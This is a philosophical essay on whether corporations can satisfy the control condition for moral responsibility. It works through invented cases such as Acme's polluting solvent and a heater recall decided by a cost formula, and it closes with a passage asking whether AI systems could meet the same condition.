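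Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, illustrate the first premise with Acme, an imaginary manufacturer of industrial chemicals. Acme's goals are to be profitable and environmentally responsible, and it holds that developing new products is a good way to increase profit. It therefore plans a new product line that it will run in an environmentally responsible way. We would expect Acme to weaken its environmental commitment if this approach proved wildly expensive, and to advertise the approach and make it more central to the business if customers loved it. So Acme's commitments change in response to events and guide what it does next. Björnsson and Hess call them "rationally equivalent" to beliefs, desires and intentions, meaning that they have all the features of those states that rational agency requires.

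Anyone who thinks that a belief must be part of a conscious mind can reject the argument at this point. Björnsson and Hess accept that some readers will take their conclusions as a reason not to define mental states by what they do. But these critics have to explain what Acme's commitments lack and why responsibility requires it.

The second premise uses the philosopher Carol Rovane's term for such a point of view, a *rational point of view*. It only has to be about as coherent as we expect a person's to be. Acme's goals of profit and clean rivers can conflict, as long as it has some way of balancing them. The point of view also includes positions about Acme itself, such as what it can afford and what it has promised, and these give Acme something like a first-person perspective.

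The third premise is the most contested, but the evidence for it is familiar. Most people who have had a job have had to apply a policy they disliked. If Acme's staff are reliable enough, Acme will pursue the new line cleanly even if none of them personally cares about profit or rivers. So we cannot infer from "Acme wants X" alone that some of Acme's members want X. Often the members do agree with the company, because they have absorbed its aims or it hired people who already shared them. Björnsson and Hess say that this agreement makes it easy to mistake the company's commitment for the members' own.

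Hess (2025), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, adds that firms do things that no individual does, such as merging with another firm. A firm full of honest people can also mislead its customers just because it is badly organised. In that case, we couldn't learn how the firm behaves by examining each employee's honesty.

### How commitments form without anyone intending them

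According to Hess, a corporation's commitments form through three kinds of process, all of which are likely to be at work in any large company. The first is explicit reasoning, in which the board votes and the company builds the majority's decision into the way it runs. The directors are supposed to vote from the company's point of view, so even a unanimous vote need not reflect any director's personal preference.

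The second is distributed decision-making. Large companies divide work among specialists, and the people involved in a decision rarely have time to meet. Suppose Acme's researchers recommend a cheaper solvent, the purchasing department finds that only one supplier can deliver enough of it, and the engineers adapt the plant to that supplier's product. Each department answers its own question and passes the result on, and Acme ends up committed to a process that nobody proposed as a whole. Hess says none of the other leading accounts of group agency allows for this, although companies could hardly operate without it.

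The third is culture. People learn from their colleagues what gets done and what gets ignored, and the company can acquire a settled goal or attitude without anyone deciding on it. In a passage that List quotes, Hess describes "masses of people going through the motions of doing their jobs" who are never in a position to see the commitments they are creating.

This is why Hess does not require members to intend to act on the company's commitments or even know about them. It must be true that they would not have acted as they did without those commitments, and the commitments must also make sense of the act, in the way that wanting to catch a ball makes sense of reaching for it. The second condition is needed because an accountant would not have filled in a tax form without the tax code, but the filing is not the government's act. If Acme develops a new product line because it wants one, both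 conditions are met.

The last premise is close to Fischer and Ravizza's theory, so anyone who rejects that theory for human beings will reject the premise too. Accepting the theory does not settle the matter, since McKenna and Haji both defend versions of it for individuals but have concluded that collectives probably cannot meet their standards. Hess replies that most of the difficulties they raise apply to earlier accounts of corporate agency and not to hers. She also holds that blaming Acme does not excuse its members, who remain responsible for what they contribute.

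### A process that turns out to pollute

We have said little so far about what it would mean for a company to *notice* a moral reason. Hess considers a case in which Acme adopts new practices and then finds that they damage the environment. Acme may respond by rejecting the practices, modifying them or affirming them. We need more detail to test this case against the clauses of guidance control. Suppose the new process releases a solvent that kills the fish in a river. The plant's chemists discover this during the first year and report it to the committee that oversees Acme's products. The committee decides to carry on. The act in question is running the process in the second year.

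We have to hold fixed the process that produced the decision, in which the plant reports to the committee and the committee decides in light of Acme's goals. If a regulator had locked the gates, production would have stopped, but we would learn nothing about how the committee responds to reasons. A threatened fine is different, because the committee would take it into account.

**Recognition.** Hess says that if Acme's members notice the damage and take no outward action at all, the members have discovered it and Acme has not. This seems right, but if only a change in Acme's conduct counted as outward action, recognising a reason would be the same as reacting to it, and Acme could never knowingly do wrong. It is better to count the chemist's report as an outward action. Acme then recognises the damage once the report reaches the committee and the committee has to deal with it, and Acme reacts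 if the committee changes the process. On this reading, Acme recognised the damage in our case and carried on.

Hess also allows that Acme could discover the damage without a meeting. Its documents may record the damage, where anyone could look it up, without any member having noticed what they show. As various costs mount, different members may respond bit by bit until the company is again in the habit of running a clean plant. This is harder to accept as recognition, because a file that nobody has read is like a letter you have not opened, and if the mounting costs are what move people, the company may be responding to the costs alone. Those costs could include harm to the river, but the example works equally well if they are all repair bills.

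Suppose Acme's committee would catch poisoned rivers and leaking fumes but miss damage to lakes. If the law requires Acme to sample rivers and nobody has ever thought of sampling lakes, an outsider can understand this pattern, even if it is not admirable. We can often explain a company's blind spots by looking at who measures what and who reports to whom. It is harder to explain why a person sees one reason and misses another.

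Acme's goal of being environmentally responsible gives the committee a reason to count dead fish against the process even if the deaths cost Acme nothing. People disagree about whether Acme thereby sees the reason *as* moral, but the clause requires only that some of the reasons Acme recognises are moral.

**Reaction.** If the solvent had reached the town's drinking water, the committee would have shut the process down for that reason. One such scenario is enough for weak reactivity. But Mele's case of Fred, who would leave his house only if it were on fire, gives us reason to require more than that. If the committee would stop the process only to keep townspeople from being poisoned, Acme's control over what it does to fish is doubtful. Its control is much clearer if it would have fitted a filter at a modest cost to save the fish. Björnsson and Hess expect Acme to weaken its environmental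 commitment when the cost becomes extreme, but many responsible people would do the same.

Todd and Tognazzini would add that Acme must have been able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act. Acme did recognise the dead fish, so it meets this condition. It would less clearly meet the condition if the act had poisoned a lake that nobody sampled. That would depend on whether a worried chemist had any way to warn the committee. If there was a way and nobody used it, Acme could have recognised the reason. If there was none, it seems that Acme could not have, and we would then have to decide how much this excuses a company that could have set one up.

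So in the second year Acme knew what it was doing and, provided that the process was its own, had guidance control over running the process. In the first year it may have had the same control but not the knowledge. Whether that ignorance excuses it depends on why it had not checked, as with a doctor who gives the wrong blood because she did not read the chart. Different details could have produced a different verdict. Hess later distinguished having a capacity from using it. She thinks any firm organised well enough to function should have the capacities it needs to meet at least some kinds of moral obligation, but whether a given firm uses them is a separate question.

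### Companies that answer back

Pettit has a simpler argument. Corporations are *conversable* agents, conversable agents are fit to be held responsible, and so corporations are too. He spends most of the argument explaining what "conversable" means.

Pettit imagines a small robot that moves around a table, setting fallen bottles upright. It counts as an agent under a definition much like List's, but you cannot ask it what it is doing or persuade it to stop. A company, by contrast, employs people to explain its aims, defend its judgements and make promises in its name.

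Pettit says that these spokespeople *avow* attitudes, rather than only reporting what the members think, as a pollster does. If someone asks whether you intend to come to a party, you normally make up your mind and say so, rather than studying your own behaviour and making a prediction. If you then fail to turn up, you can say that you changed your mind, but not that you were mistaken about what you intended. If you promised to come, you cannot excuse yourself by saying that you changed your mind either. People give up these excuses because others will then rely on them.

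Suppose a company's officers agree to repay a loan by a certain date. Shareholders cannot say later that the officers were wrong about the company's intentions, because under the company's rules the officers' agreement made repaying by that date the company's intention. The officers have this authority because the other members have agreed, openly or tacitly, to act on what the officers say. The members have a motive to do so, since otherwise nobody would lend the company money.

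Pettit takes his conditions for responsibility from the traditional catechism's account of serious sin. The agent must face a choice that matters, be in a position to judge the options by shared standards, and be able to choose on the basis of that judgement. The last two conditions resemble receptivity and reactivity, but they are more demanding than a theory that requires only one reaction in one imagined case, because they concern the agent's judgement about the actual choice.

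A company can judge that an action is wrong if its members can, because its directors can put "It would be wrong to sell this" on the agenda, discuss it and vote. Pettit argues for the same conclusion in a different way. He thinks a company that sold toxic food would refute itself if it pleaded that it cannot tell right from wrong, because it would need the concepts of right and wrong to make the plea, and having those concepts would give it the ability to judge. That doesn't follow, since a colour-blind man has some grasp of the concepts of red and green and can still say, without contradicting himself, that he cannot tell them apart. Whether the company also understands its judgement depends on whether its members' understanding can count as its own.

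Or the company might plead that it knew selling toxic food was wrong but had no system for stopping its staff from doing it. Pettit replies that it could have set one up, and that an agent that can give itself a capacity already has that capacity. That is not true in general, since someone who is able to learn Portuguese may not yet be able to speak it. Pettit partly concedes this when he excuses the company on the first or second occasion, while it needs more time. He can still fairly say that a company that never sets up the system is to blame for not doing so. This also answers the question about Acme's unsampled lake, since a company can usually create the channels through which bad news would reach it. An individual who is blind to some kind of reason rarely has such an obvious remedy.

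Pettit also insists that holding people responsible differs from training a dog, because we do it openly and offer them reasons. Conditioning a person tends to fail once the person sees through it, which is why we laugh at his example of a cartoon boss who says, "They tell me, Jones, that you respond well to intimidation".

Pettit's view is closer to Schlick's than it may appear. He considers someone who has the capacity to do the right thing but fails because of a glitch in the brain. He argues that we should still blame them, because if we excused every failure that had such an explanation, the practice of holding people responsible would lose its power to regulate conduct. That is a good reason for having the practice, but it does not obviously show that the person deserves blame. Similarly, it is easy to find regulatory reasons for blaming corporations, but these do not obviously show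 that corporations deserve it. Pettit's argument is stronger where it relies on what the company could have understood and done.

Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, put even more weight on relationships with others. They ask whether a corporation can recognise the relations of authority between itself and other moral agents, whereas much of the literature, they say, asks whether it can identify moral reasons for itself. For Acme, this would presumably mean treating a complaint from the people who fish in the river as a demand they are entitled to make, and not only as information about the water.

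### Could the company have done otherwise?

Hess's account, like Fischer and Ravizza's, does not make responsibility depend on having alternatives, but List tries to show that corporations have them too. He sets three requirements for free will: the agent must act on intentions, must sometimes have more than one option genuinely open to it, and must control what it does through those intentions. To show that corporations meet the first requirement, he relies on his argument that firms and states are literally agents.

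List points to ordinary decisions as evidence for the second. A court that has not yet reached a verdict may convict or acquit, and a firm considering a new market may enter it or stay out. Our best theories of courts and firms describe them as facing choices, and he thinks that if we accept those theories, we should accept that the choices are real.

Suppose, however, that determinism is true, so that the state of every person at Acme settles what each of them will do. List's answer depends on describing the same events at two levels. Consider two possible states of Acme's staff, x and y, each specified down to the last brain cell. In both, Acme as a company has not yet decided whether to fit a filter. State x inevitably leads to Acme fitting one, and state y inevitably leads to Acme not fitting one. But a theory that describes Acme only as a company describes both states as "undecided",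 and either future can follow from that state. So there can be branching at the level of the company even if there is none at the level of its members.

An incompatibilist will reply that Acme was actually in one of the two states. If it was in x, it was always going to fit the filter, and the other future seems open only because the description leaves something out. List thinks this reply uses the wrong notion of possibility. When we say an election could go either way, we don't mean anything about particles, and he thinks theories of agency should settle what an agent can do. Wolf's reply to determinism is similar. List's view makes good sense of how we talk about companies, but it is more doubtful that it gives libertarians, who think free will requires determinism to be false, what they wanted. List adds that we have no particular reason to think a company's members are deterministic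 anyway.

The third requirement is that the company's intention makes the difference to what it does. The act would not have happened without the intention, and it would still have happened if the company had held the same intention in slightly different circumstances. List argues that corporate intentions usually pass this test, but the exact pattern of members' opinions may not.

A board of nine, with three directors like A, three like B and three like C, shows this better than a board of three. On the board of three, every premise passed by two votes to one, so the firm would not have installed the device if any director had changed a Yes to a No. On the board of nine, each premise passes by six votes to three. If any one director changed a Yes to a No, the premise would still pass by five to four, and the firm would still install the device. Its commitment to S explains the installation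 in a way that no single director's vote does. List notes that his conclusion also holds when votes are close, because an individual's opinion and the firm's intention can both make a difference.

He does not think that free will is enough for moral responsibility. Chimpanzees may have a basic form of free will, he says, but we do not hold them responsible because they lack our capacity to think about what they ought to do. So even if his argument succeeds, the receptive part of responsiveness must still be established in some other way.

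### Where the accounts differ

None of the three accounts requires a corporation to be conscious. List says that his argument works only if free will and consciousness are separate, and Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that a corporation could act on moral principles without being conscious. The accounts disagree about how much freedom responsibility requires and which of a company's actions express its own attitudes.

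Whether List's extra condition matters depends on the underlying theory of responsibility. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, Acme needs no alternatives to be responsible, and List has proved more than he had to. If Wolf is right that blame requires the ability to do otherwise, Hess's account needs something like List's condition. Pettit takes a middle position. He says that someone who fails to use a capacity could have done otherwise, by which he means that they had the capacity. He does not think this requires a will outside the natural order of causes.

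The disagreement about attitudes matters more for corporations. Pettit thinks a corporation forms attitudes only when its members subscribe to suitable words, and that, unlike a human being, it has no attitudes that arise from adjustments its members don't notice. Hess thinks much of a corporation's point of view arises from such adjustments. She criticises List and Pettit for basing a group's commitments on what its members prefer, because she thinks those commitments depend on what the members *do*. List cites her work on distributed decisions in support of his own conclusion, so he may not see the difference as deep. But the safety-device example, in which the firm's position results from votes, fits Pettit's account more closely than hers.

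Suppose the night shift at Acme gets into the habit of flushing the tanks into the river. Nobody has ordered or discussed it, and the workers do it because everything at Acme rewards speed. Hess can say that this is Acme's own act because it comes from Acme's culture. Pettit cannot say that Acme formed an intention to flush the tanks, but he can still blame Acme, because he thinks we may hold an agent to common standards that it knows about and has not disowned. Acme knows that people expect it not to poison the river, and it could have checked what the night shift was doing.

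Hess and Pettit would therefore both blame Acme, but they would test different mechanisms. On Hess's account, we have to ask whether the culture that led to the flushing can respond to moral reasons, and it is hard to say how a habit nobody has put into words could recognise one. On Pettit's account, we have to ask why the people who deal with complaints and inspections did not find out, which an investigator can try to answer. Hess's account covers more of what companies do, but Pettit's gives us a better idea of where to look for receptivity.

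## Does a corporation see moral reasons as moral?

We counted Acme as recognising a moral reason when its committee received the plant's report about the dead fish. A sceptic can object that only the chemist who saw the fish and the few managers who read her report recognised that reason, so the responsiveness is theirs and not Acme's.

### Whether the members do all the recognising

Björnsson and Hess reply by comparing a company's members with the processes inside a person. A person's decisions depend entirely on events in her brain, but we do not conclude that her nerve cells made them. She keeps control as long as her own commitments and reasoning largely shape how those events affect what she does. Members can likewise influence everything Acme does without taking control from it, as long as Acme's own commitments largely shape that influence.

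This shows that a company can have a capacity that depends on its parts, but not that Acme has this particular capacity. Nerve cells don't recognise reasons, so when a person recognises one, only the person could have done so. At Acme, the chemist knows why dead fish matter, so the recognition may be the chemist's rather than the company's. We need a case in which a company responds to a moral reason that its members, as individuals, do not care about.

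Rozeboom's *Corporate Moral Credit* describes a company whose policies can affect its contractors' private lives, such as rules about what they post on social media. The company adopts a procedure for writing these policies that requires staff to leave room for contractors' own decisions, ask for their views, and not ignore those views without very strong and morally comparable reasons. Nobody involved respects the contractors' right to run their own lives. The chief executive likes the procedure because he thinks it will make contractors more innovative, and the finance director likes it because replacing contractors is expensive. The staff follow it because their bonuses depend on following company policy.

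Suppose a contractor objects that a draft policy would stop her from posting about her church, and the company changes the draft. The company would have kept the draft if she had not objected. It responded to her objection because of a procedure, but no member of the company values that procedure for the reason that justifies it. Rozeboom adds that the company could replace all these members without changing how it treats contractors.

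However, the procedure could not work if the staff had no moral understanding. Someone has to judge whether the company's reason for overriding a contractor is morally comparable to hers, and psychopaths might do this badly. So the objection is right that a company depends on its members' moral understanding. But it doesn't follow that the responsiveness is theirs alone. Without the procedure, a manager working for his bonus would not have asked the contractor anything, and would have had no reason to listen if she had complained.

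Björnsson and Hess describe another way in which a company's position can differ from its members' opinions. In their case, a competitor, B-Corp, accuses the company Acme of polluting a river. Acme's own records seem to support the accusation, so the board votes that Acme is responsible, reprimands the managers and prepares to clean up the river. Many members may privately think this is a mistake. Then consultants find that the pollution came from B-Corp's plant, and Acme withdraws its apologies. Acme's position followed the evidence both times, but its members' private opinions need not have changed.

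The objection that a firm's members do this, rather than the firm itself, is much stronger against small firms. Morrison and colleagues mention Masterpiece Cakeshop, a Colorado bakery that refused to sell wedding cakes to same-sex couples. People seem to have directed their anger mostly at its owner, Jack Phillips, which was reasonable. If one person makes all of a firm's important decisions, the firm cannot notice a moral reason that person misses, and it has no rule that would make that person act on a reason they would rather ignore.

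### A recall that waits for the lawsuits

B-Corp's accusation also caused a public outcry, and a board that votes against its private opinion may be responding to the outcry rather than to the harm to the river. This suggests a different objection, which is that a firm whose purpose is to make money registers harm only as a cost, such as a fine or bad publicity.

Suppose a company has sold 200,000 heaters and learns that a faulty thermostat will burn about ten customers. A recall would cost $12 per heater, or $2.4 million. Its lawyers expect it to pay each burned customer $100,000, or $1 million in total. The company recalls a product only when the expected cost of lawsuits exceeds the cost of the recall, so it leaves the heaters in people's homes.

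At first this company seems receptive to harm, because it would recall the heaters if the fault were going to burn thirty people. But in that scenario both the number of burns and the size of the legal bill have changed. We can find out which of them matters by changing one at a time:

| Customers burned | Legal position | Expected legal cost | Recall for $2.4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 each | $1 million | No |
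| 30 | $100,000 each | $3 million | Yes |
| 30 | The law caps damages at $50,000 each | $1.5 million | No |
| 30 | Nobody can sue | Nothing | No |
| None | Groundless claims that are expensive to settle | $3 million | Yes |

The company's decision matches its financial interest in every row. If a company watched for fines or hostile newspaper stories instead, its decisions would depend on those in the same way.

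Whether the company recognises a moral reason depends on what "recognises" requires. The company has the expected number of burns on file, and that number counts morally against leaving the heaters where they are. But Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires more than having this fact. The agent must see that there is *sufficient reason* not to do what it is doing. This company treats the burns only as evidence about lawsuits, and treats the lawsuits as the reason to move the heaters. In the same way, a burglar who checks whether the neighbours are at home considers them only as possible witnesses. So if we test only the process that applies this formula, the company fails the requirement to recognise some moral reasons.

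The company would not have to think of the burns as a moral matter to pass the test. As Rozeboom notes, on a widely held view an agent can respond to a moral reason without regarding it as one. A man who pulls a child away from a hot stove, for example, need not be thinking about duty. It would be enough for the company to give the burns some weight apart from what they cost it.

We can test for this by asking whether the company would have recalled the heaters if the recall had cost only $50,000 more than the lawsuits, instead of $1.4 million more. If it would have done so to spare its customers, then it recognises the burns as a reason, though it may give them far too little weight. The company can still care about profit. Rozeboom allows for mixed motives even in companies that deserve moral credit.

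This has the awkward consequence that a company that gives its customers' injuries a little weight can be to blame for not giving them more, while a company that gives them none seems to escape blame. Morrison and colleagues offer part of an answer in discussing a company that always justifies itself by profit. They deny that such a company is a moral agent if it cannot recognise other people's moral authority, but if it can and does not bother, they hold that it is simply acting immorally. We cannot tell from the formula alone which is true of the heater company. We would have to know whether the company could have listened to an engineer who said "we can't leave these in people's bedrooms".

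We can also look at the earlier decision to adopt the formula. If the board discussed whether injuries should count for anything in themselves and decided that they should not, it recognised the moral reason then, and the company can be responsible for the formula's later results.

Hormio (2024) offers a way to avoid the problem in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, arguing that governments, universities and corporations can be appropriate targets of moral feelings and judgements without being moral agents, because they can maintain and express moral positions of their own. On this view, we could criticise the heater company for breaking its published promise to put safety first. But a promise that never affects the company's decisions gives it no more control over what it does, so a reasons-responsiveness theorist cannot accept that maintaining and expressing a moral position is enough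 for moral responsibility.

A competitor of the heater company might record the danger to customers in its committee's minutes as an objection to leaving the heaters in use, and then do whatever the lawyers' figures recommend. The two companies would act the same way in every row of the table. Yet the competitor may satisfy the 1998 theory, which lets a company see a moral reason and react only to money. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to examine how each company deliberates. The words in the minutes might only reflect the secretary's habits. They are better evidence that the company sees a moral reason if the objection affects something else it does, such as how it writes the warning label or designs the next model.

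A company's concern for its customers can count as moral even if it began as concern for money. Björnsson and Hess allow that Acme may have adopted its policy of compensating victims partly to protect its image. But once the policy is in place, Acme compensates victims because it finds itself responsible, even at some cost, without calculating whether doing so is profitable. Rozeboom makes a similar point about children, whose parents often teach them to respect others by threatening punishment. This is convincing unless the company reviews its policies every year and drops those that are no longer profitable. In that case, the review is arguably part of the process we should be testing, and the policy still depends on profit.

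The law can make it harder for a company to treat moral reasons as moral. Morrison and colleagues point out that a legal system that gives shareholders complete primacy may limit how far a company can change in response to other people's claims. Björnsson and Hess mention newer legal forms, such as the benefit corporation, that leave more room for aims besides shareholders' profit. They also note that even Milton Friedman, who wrote that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, wanted firms to do so without deception or fraud. A firm that followed his advice would give up some profitable lies, so it would not be deciding by a formula like the heater company's.

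### Blameworthy but unblamable

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused an oil spill that lasted five months. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that everyone in New Orleans, where he lived, was angry with BP, but nobody could find quite where to direct the anger. Some people boycotted petrol stations with BP's name on them. BP had sold those stations years before, so the boycott hurt independent owners. Shoemaker thinks this confusion reflects a paradox:

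1. A company can judge, respond to reasons and act on a decision that none of its members endorsed. If the decision is wrong and no member is to blame for it, the company is blameworthy.
2. If an agent is blameworthy, it must be possible to blame it sensibly.
3. Angry blame demands remorse, which means a painful recognition of what one did from the victim's point of view.
4. A company cannot have this recognition, so it makes no sense to blame one angrily.
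5. So the company is not blameworthy after all.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. Shoemaker defends the third premise by asking what makes us stop being angry. Apologies, compensation and promises to do better help, but psychologists have found that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness much better than anything else. If we discover that someone apologized without feeling any remorse, we are likely to take back our forgiveness. The fourth premise assumes that companies have no feelings, which most defenders of corporate responsibility accept.

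McKenna's version of the worry bears more directly on recognising reasons. According to Shoemaker, McKenna thinks that we need our emotional capacities to grasp morally important reasons, and that we must be able to resent others to understand what their resentment demands. If so, a company without emotions could not see moral reasons properly and would fail the theory's receptivity requirement.

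Björnsson and Hess argue that corporate practices can do what guilt and indignation do for us, which is to draw attention to what matters morally and stop other concerns from crowding it out. A company can hire people who are good at spotting wrongs and give them authority, and it can use promotions, penalties and policies to keep its staff's attention on moral matters, as it does with profit. The company may even notice more moral reasons than any one member does, because many members can contribute what they see.

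Shoemaker accepts that a company can have an equivalent of guilt in this sense. He claims that remorse is different because its point is simply for wrongdoers to see what they did to us as we see it, not to inform or motivate anyone. If he is right, the paradox does not threaten a company's ability to recognise reasons. If seeing a harm through the victim's eyes reveals a further reason that the company would otherwise have missed, the company can usually learn of it by asking the victim or by listening to an employee who can imagine the harm. If it reveals no further reason, a company that cannot see things this way has not missed one.

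Shoemaker solves the paradox by rejecting the idea that there is only one kind of responsibility. He distinguishes three, which depend on different capacities and call for different responses:

| Kind of responsibility | What the agent must be able to do | Fitting responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Care about things or be committed to them, and so have a character | Admiration, disdain |
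| Answerability | Weigh reasons and decide, and so be able to say why it acted | Approval, disapproval |
| Accountability | Take in other people's interests as those people see and feel them | Gratitude, anger |

An agent can have one of these capacities without the others. Shoemaker thinks, for example, that psychopaths may deserve disdain for their cruelty without being fitting targets of anger or moral disapproval. He concludes that companies are answerable but not accountable. BP can explain why it cut corners, and we can disapprove of its reasons and protest until it changes its policy, but it is a mistake to be angry with BP the way we are angry with a friend who has let us down.

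Others have tried to resolve the paradox by arguing that protest is the central feature of all blame. Protest demands a change in conduct, and a company can change its conduct. Shoemaker replies that people can protest without blaming anyone. He thinks Sister Helen Prejean does this when she leads a candlelight vigil outside a prison before an execution to draw attention to the practice. People can also blame without protesting, as when we blame those who love us for their lapses, although they have never denied that we matter.

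His solution fits the theory of guidance control rather well, because a company with such control should be answerable for what it does. Anyone who thinks blame must include anger will conclude that such a company is only partly responsible.

Anger at companies may not be so confused. The people who boycotted the petrol stations were wrong about who owned them, but that kind of mistake is common in ordinary disputes. Morrison and colleagues describe the reaction in 2017 when David Dao was seriously injured while being forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. People had no difficulty directing their anger at United, and they became angrier when it tried to blame Dao. This doesn't prove that their anger was fitting, but it counts against the idea that such anger has no target.

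Shoemaker also argues that there is no fact about whether a company's apology is sincere. If BP has investigated, apologised and paid, and we still wonder whether it meant the apology, he thinks there is nothing left to find out. Morrison and colleagues reply that we cannot be certain of another person's sincerity either, and have to rely on credible signals. Shoemaker ends with a similar concession, that a company might be accountable to some degree if it set up a response that starts automatically whenever it does wrong and is expensive enough to show that it is serious. For the heater company, a binding rule to recall any product likely to burn five people, whatever the lawyers estimate, would be such a response. It would also give injuries weight of their own, which the old formula did not.

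### Concern for the person and the authority of a claim

Rozeboom thinks that even if a company gives harm to others some weight in its own right, this is not enough for full moral credit. He illustrates the point with two people. Charity enjoys helping people the way someone else might enjoy baking bread. Carey takes no special pleasure in helping, but she cares about the people she meets. Both help a stranger for the same moral reason, that he needs help. Most of us would give Carey more credit, because the stranger matters to her, whereas for Charity he is an opportunity to do something she likes.

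In 2020 Salesforce promised to double the number of its Black employees in leadership positions and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. Even if this was the right thing to do, we can wonder how much credit Salesforce deserves, since it may only have wanted to avoid public criticism.

On Rozeboom's account, Carey differs from Charity in having *direct concern*, which means that she takes other people into account whether or not they have anything to do with her other interests. Rozeboom argues that a company can have direct concern through its procedures. The procedure for contractors is an example of respect. For care, Rozeboom imagines a dairy company that checks whether its new cheese encourages people to overeat and whether waste from its suppliers' farms will harm them. The company also refuses to consider plans that would do its customers significant harm unless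 the alternative is comparable harm to someone else. The procedure must also have helped to produce the act. If the company launched a healthier cheese only because it expected to sell more, it would get no credit for having a caring procedure that played no part in the decision.

None of this shows that a company like Charity lacks control. Charity recognises that the stranger's need is a reason to help, and Rozeboom allows that Charity deserves some credit. The argument is about how much praise is due, and a company can be to blame for a wrong even if it can't earn the highest praise.

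Morrison and colleagues make the stronger claim that an agent is not a moral agent at all if it cannot recognise other people's authority to make demands of it. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. John might stop because he concludes that harassment is bad in general, in which case he has used Jane only as a source of information. Or he might stop because Jane is entitled to demand it. On this account, only the second response recognises Jane's authority, because it treats her demand as a new reason to stop.

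To meet this standard, a company must weigh people's demands because those people made them, not because of the effect on sales. It must also consider its conduct as they would see it, and answer them by either justifying what it did or making amends and changing its ways. This requires a channel open to everyone the company affects. Shareholder meetings are not enough, and neither is an employee who reads complaints on social media but cannot pass them to the people who make decisions.

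ImpactCo, an imaginary charity, does not see moral reasons as moral. It runs good schools in poor countries, and its staff believe it must keep operating no matter what. It learns that an employee has sexually abused children at one of the schools. ImpactCo appreciates that this is a terrible crime. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, decides the truth is unlikely to come out, and covers up the abuse. Morrison and colleagues say that ImpactCo can reason and choose, but that its culture allows it to consider the victims only to the extent that they affect its mission.

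It would be strange to conclude that ImpactCo is not a fitting target of blame. It knew that the crime counted against the cover-up and went ahead anyway, and we usually say the same of people who are very much to blame. Morrison and colleagues can reply that an agent may have a capacity it doesn't use, but they describe most of ImpactCo's members as unable even to imagine another way of operating. Their account seems better as a description of how ImpactCo ought to have treated the children than as a condition on whether we may blame it.

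We can keep what is right in the account and still hold ImpactCo responsible if we treat a person's claim as one type of moral reason among others. Sometimes a claim accompanies other reasons, as in ImpactCo's case, where the children's suffering counted against the cover-up even apart from their claims. Sometimes it is the only reason. Suppose a company wants to use a harmless photograph of a contractor in an advertisement, and she says no. Nothing bad would happen to her if the company used it, but she is entitled to refuse. A company that cannot recognise claims cannot recognise this reason. Under the clause that Todd and Tognazzini added, it would not be responsible for ignoring her refusal, though it could still be responsible for burning its customers.

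Acknowledging a wrong is different from answering a claim. *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes* (LeBar, 2019) describes the case of James Murphy, an American prisoner of war whom Mitsubishi forced to work in a copper mine in 1944 and 1945. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador apologised to "many people", including prisoners of war, and many of the former prisoners walked out. In 2015 senior Mitsubishi executives met Murphy, apologised for depriving the prisoners of food, water and medical treatment, and bowed to him, and he accepted the apology. Both apologies acknowledged the suffering, but only the second answered a claim, because it was addressed to someone who was owed an apology.

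LeBar doubts that this makes Mitsubishi a full member of the moral community, because he thinks the executives' remorse stood in for an attitude the company lacked. Their remorse does seem to be what moved Murphy. But none of the executives can have run the mine in 1945. They had something to apologise for on Mitsubishi's behalf only because Mitsubishi had done the wrong, and the company needed no special feeling to recognise that its debt was to Murphy.

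### Which corporations pass

The answer depends on the company and on how we understand "recognising a moral reason":

| Company | Has the relevant fact on file | Gives the harm weight of its own | Treats people's claims as reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater company with a recall formula | Yes | No | No |
| Competitor whose committee treats the danger as an objection | Yes | Yes | Not on this evidence |
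| ImpactCo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company with the contractor procedure | Yes | Yes, for contractors | Yes, for contractors |

Guidance control requires what the middle column describes. Having the fact on file is too weak a requirement, as the burglar example shows, and treating claims as reasons is necessary only when the reason against the act is a claim. So a company can meet the standard if its procedures give harm to other people some weight apart from its cost, and would do so even if the individuals carrying them out did not care. Many large organisations could meet this standard without being admirable, but a firm run by one person, or a process that compares only costs, does not.

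The answer can vary within a single company, which may listen carefully to its contractors but use a formula to decide on recalls. It can also change quickly. A company that stops sending safety reports to its committee may lose in an afternoon a capacity that people rarely lose except through illness or injury. It may even do this on purpose, so that it can later say it did not know. But such a company can still see what is wrong with that choice when it makes it, so we can blame it for the decision and for much of what follows. If its founders designed it from the start to consider only cost, the company never made such a decision, and we have to ask what the founders knew.

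## Could an AI system meet the control condition?

A corporation can rely on its chemists and its complaints staff to notice what matters morally. An AI system has no staff inside it, so it has to do for itself whatever noticing the control condition requires. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, argue that nothing in principle prevents this. Their argument runs roughly like this:

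1. An agent has the control that responsibility requires if it can detect the morally relevant features of its situation and respond to them appropriately.
2. To detect a feature, a system needs only an internal state that correlates with it.
3. AI systems can have internal states that correlate with morally relevant features.
4. AI systems can respond appropriately to at least some of those features.
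5. So nothing in principle prevents an AI system from meeting the control condition.

Suppose a swimmer is drowning. The agent must be able to detect that she needs help and then do something suitable, such as pulling her out or calling a lifeguard. It need not deliberate, because people who jump in without thinking are also responding to a reason. Plenty of machines can call for help, so the fourth premise is easy to accept. One might doubt the third, since nobody has built a sensor for "needs help". Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that we don't have one either. We notice that the swimmer is in trouble because we see and hear her waving her arms and shouting, and a machine can detect that too.

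### What a smoke alarm detects

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, a state *R* of the system correlates with a condition *S* if the presence of *R* changes the probability of *S* (P(*S* | *R*) ≠ P(*S*)). Suppose the chance that a house is on fire at a given moment is one in a million, and the chance when its smoke alarm is ringing is one in a hundred. The alarm then counts as detecting fires, even though ninety-nine rings in a hundred are false alarms. A fire that threatens a sleeping family is a morally relevant feature of the situation, and waking them is an appropriate response. So the smoke alarm seems to have the control that responsibility requires, even though nobody thinks smoke alarms deserve praise.

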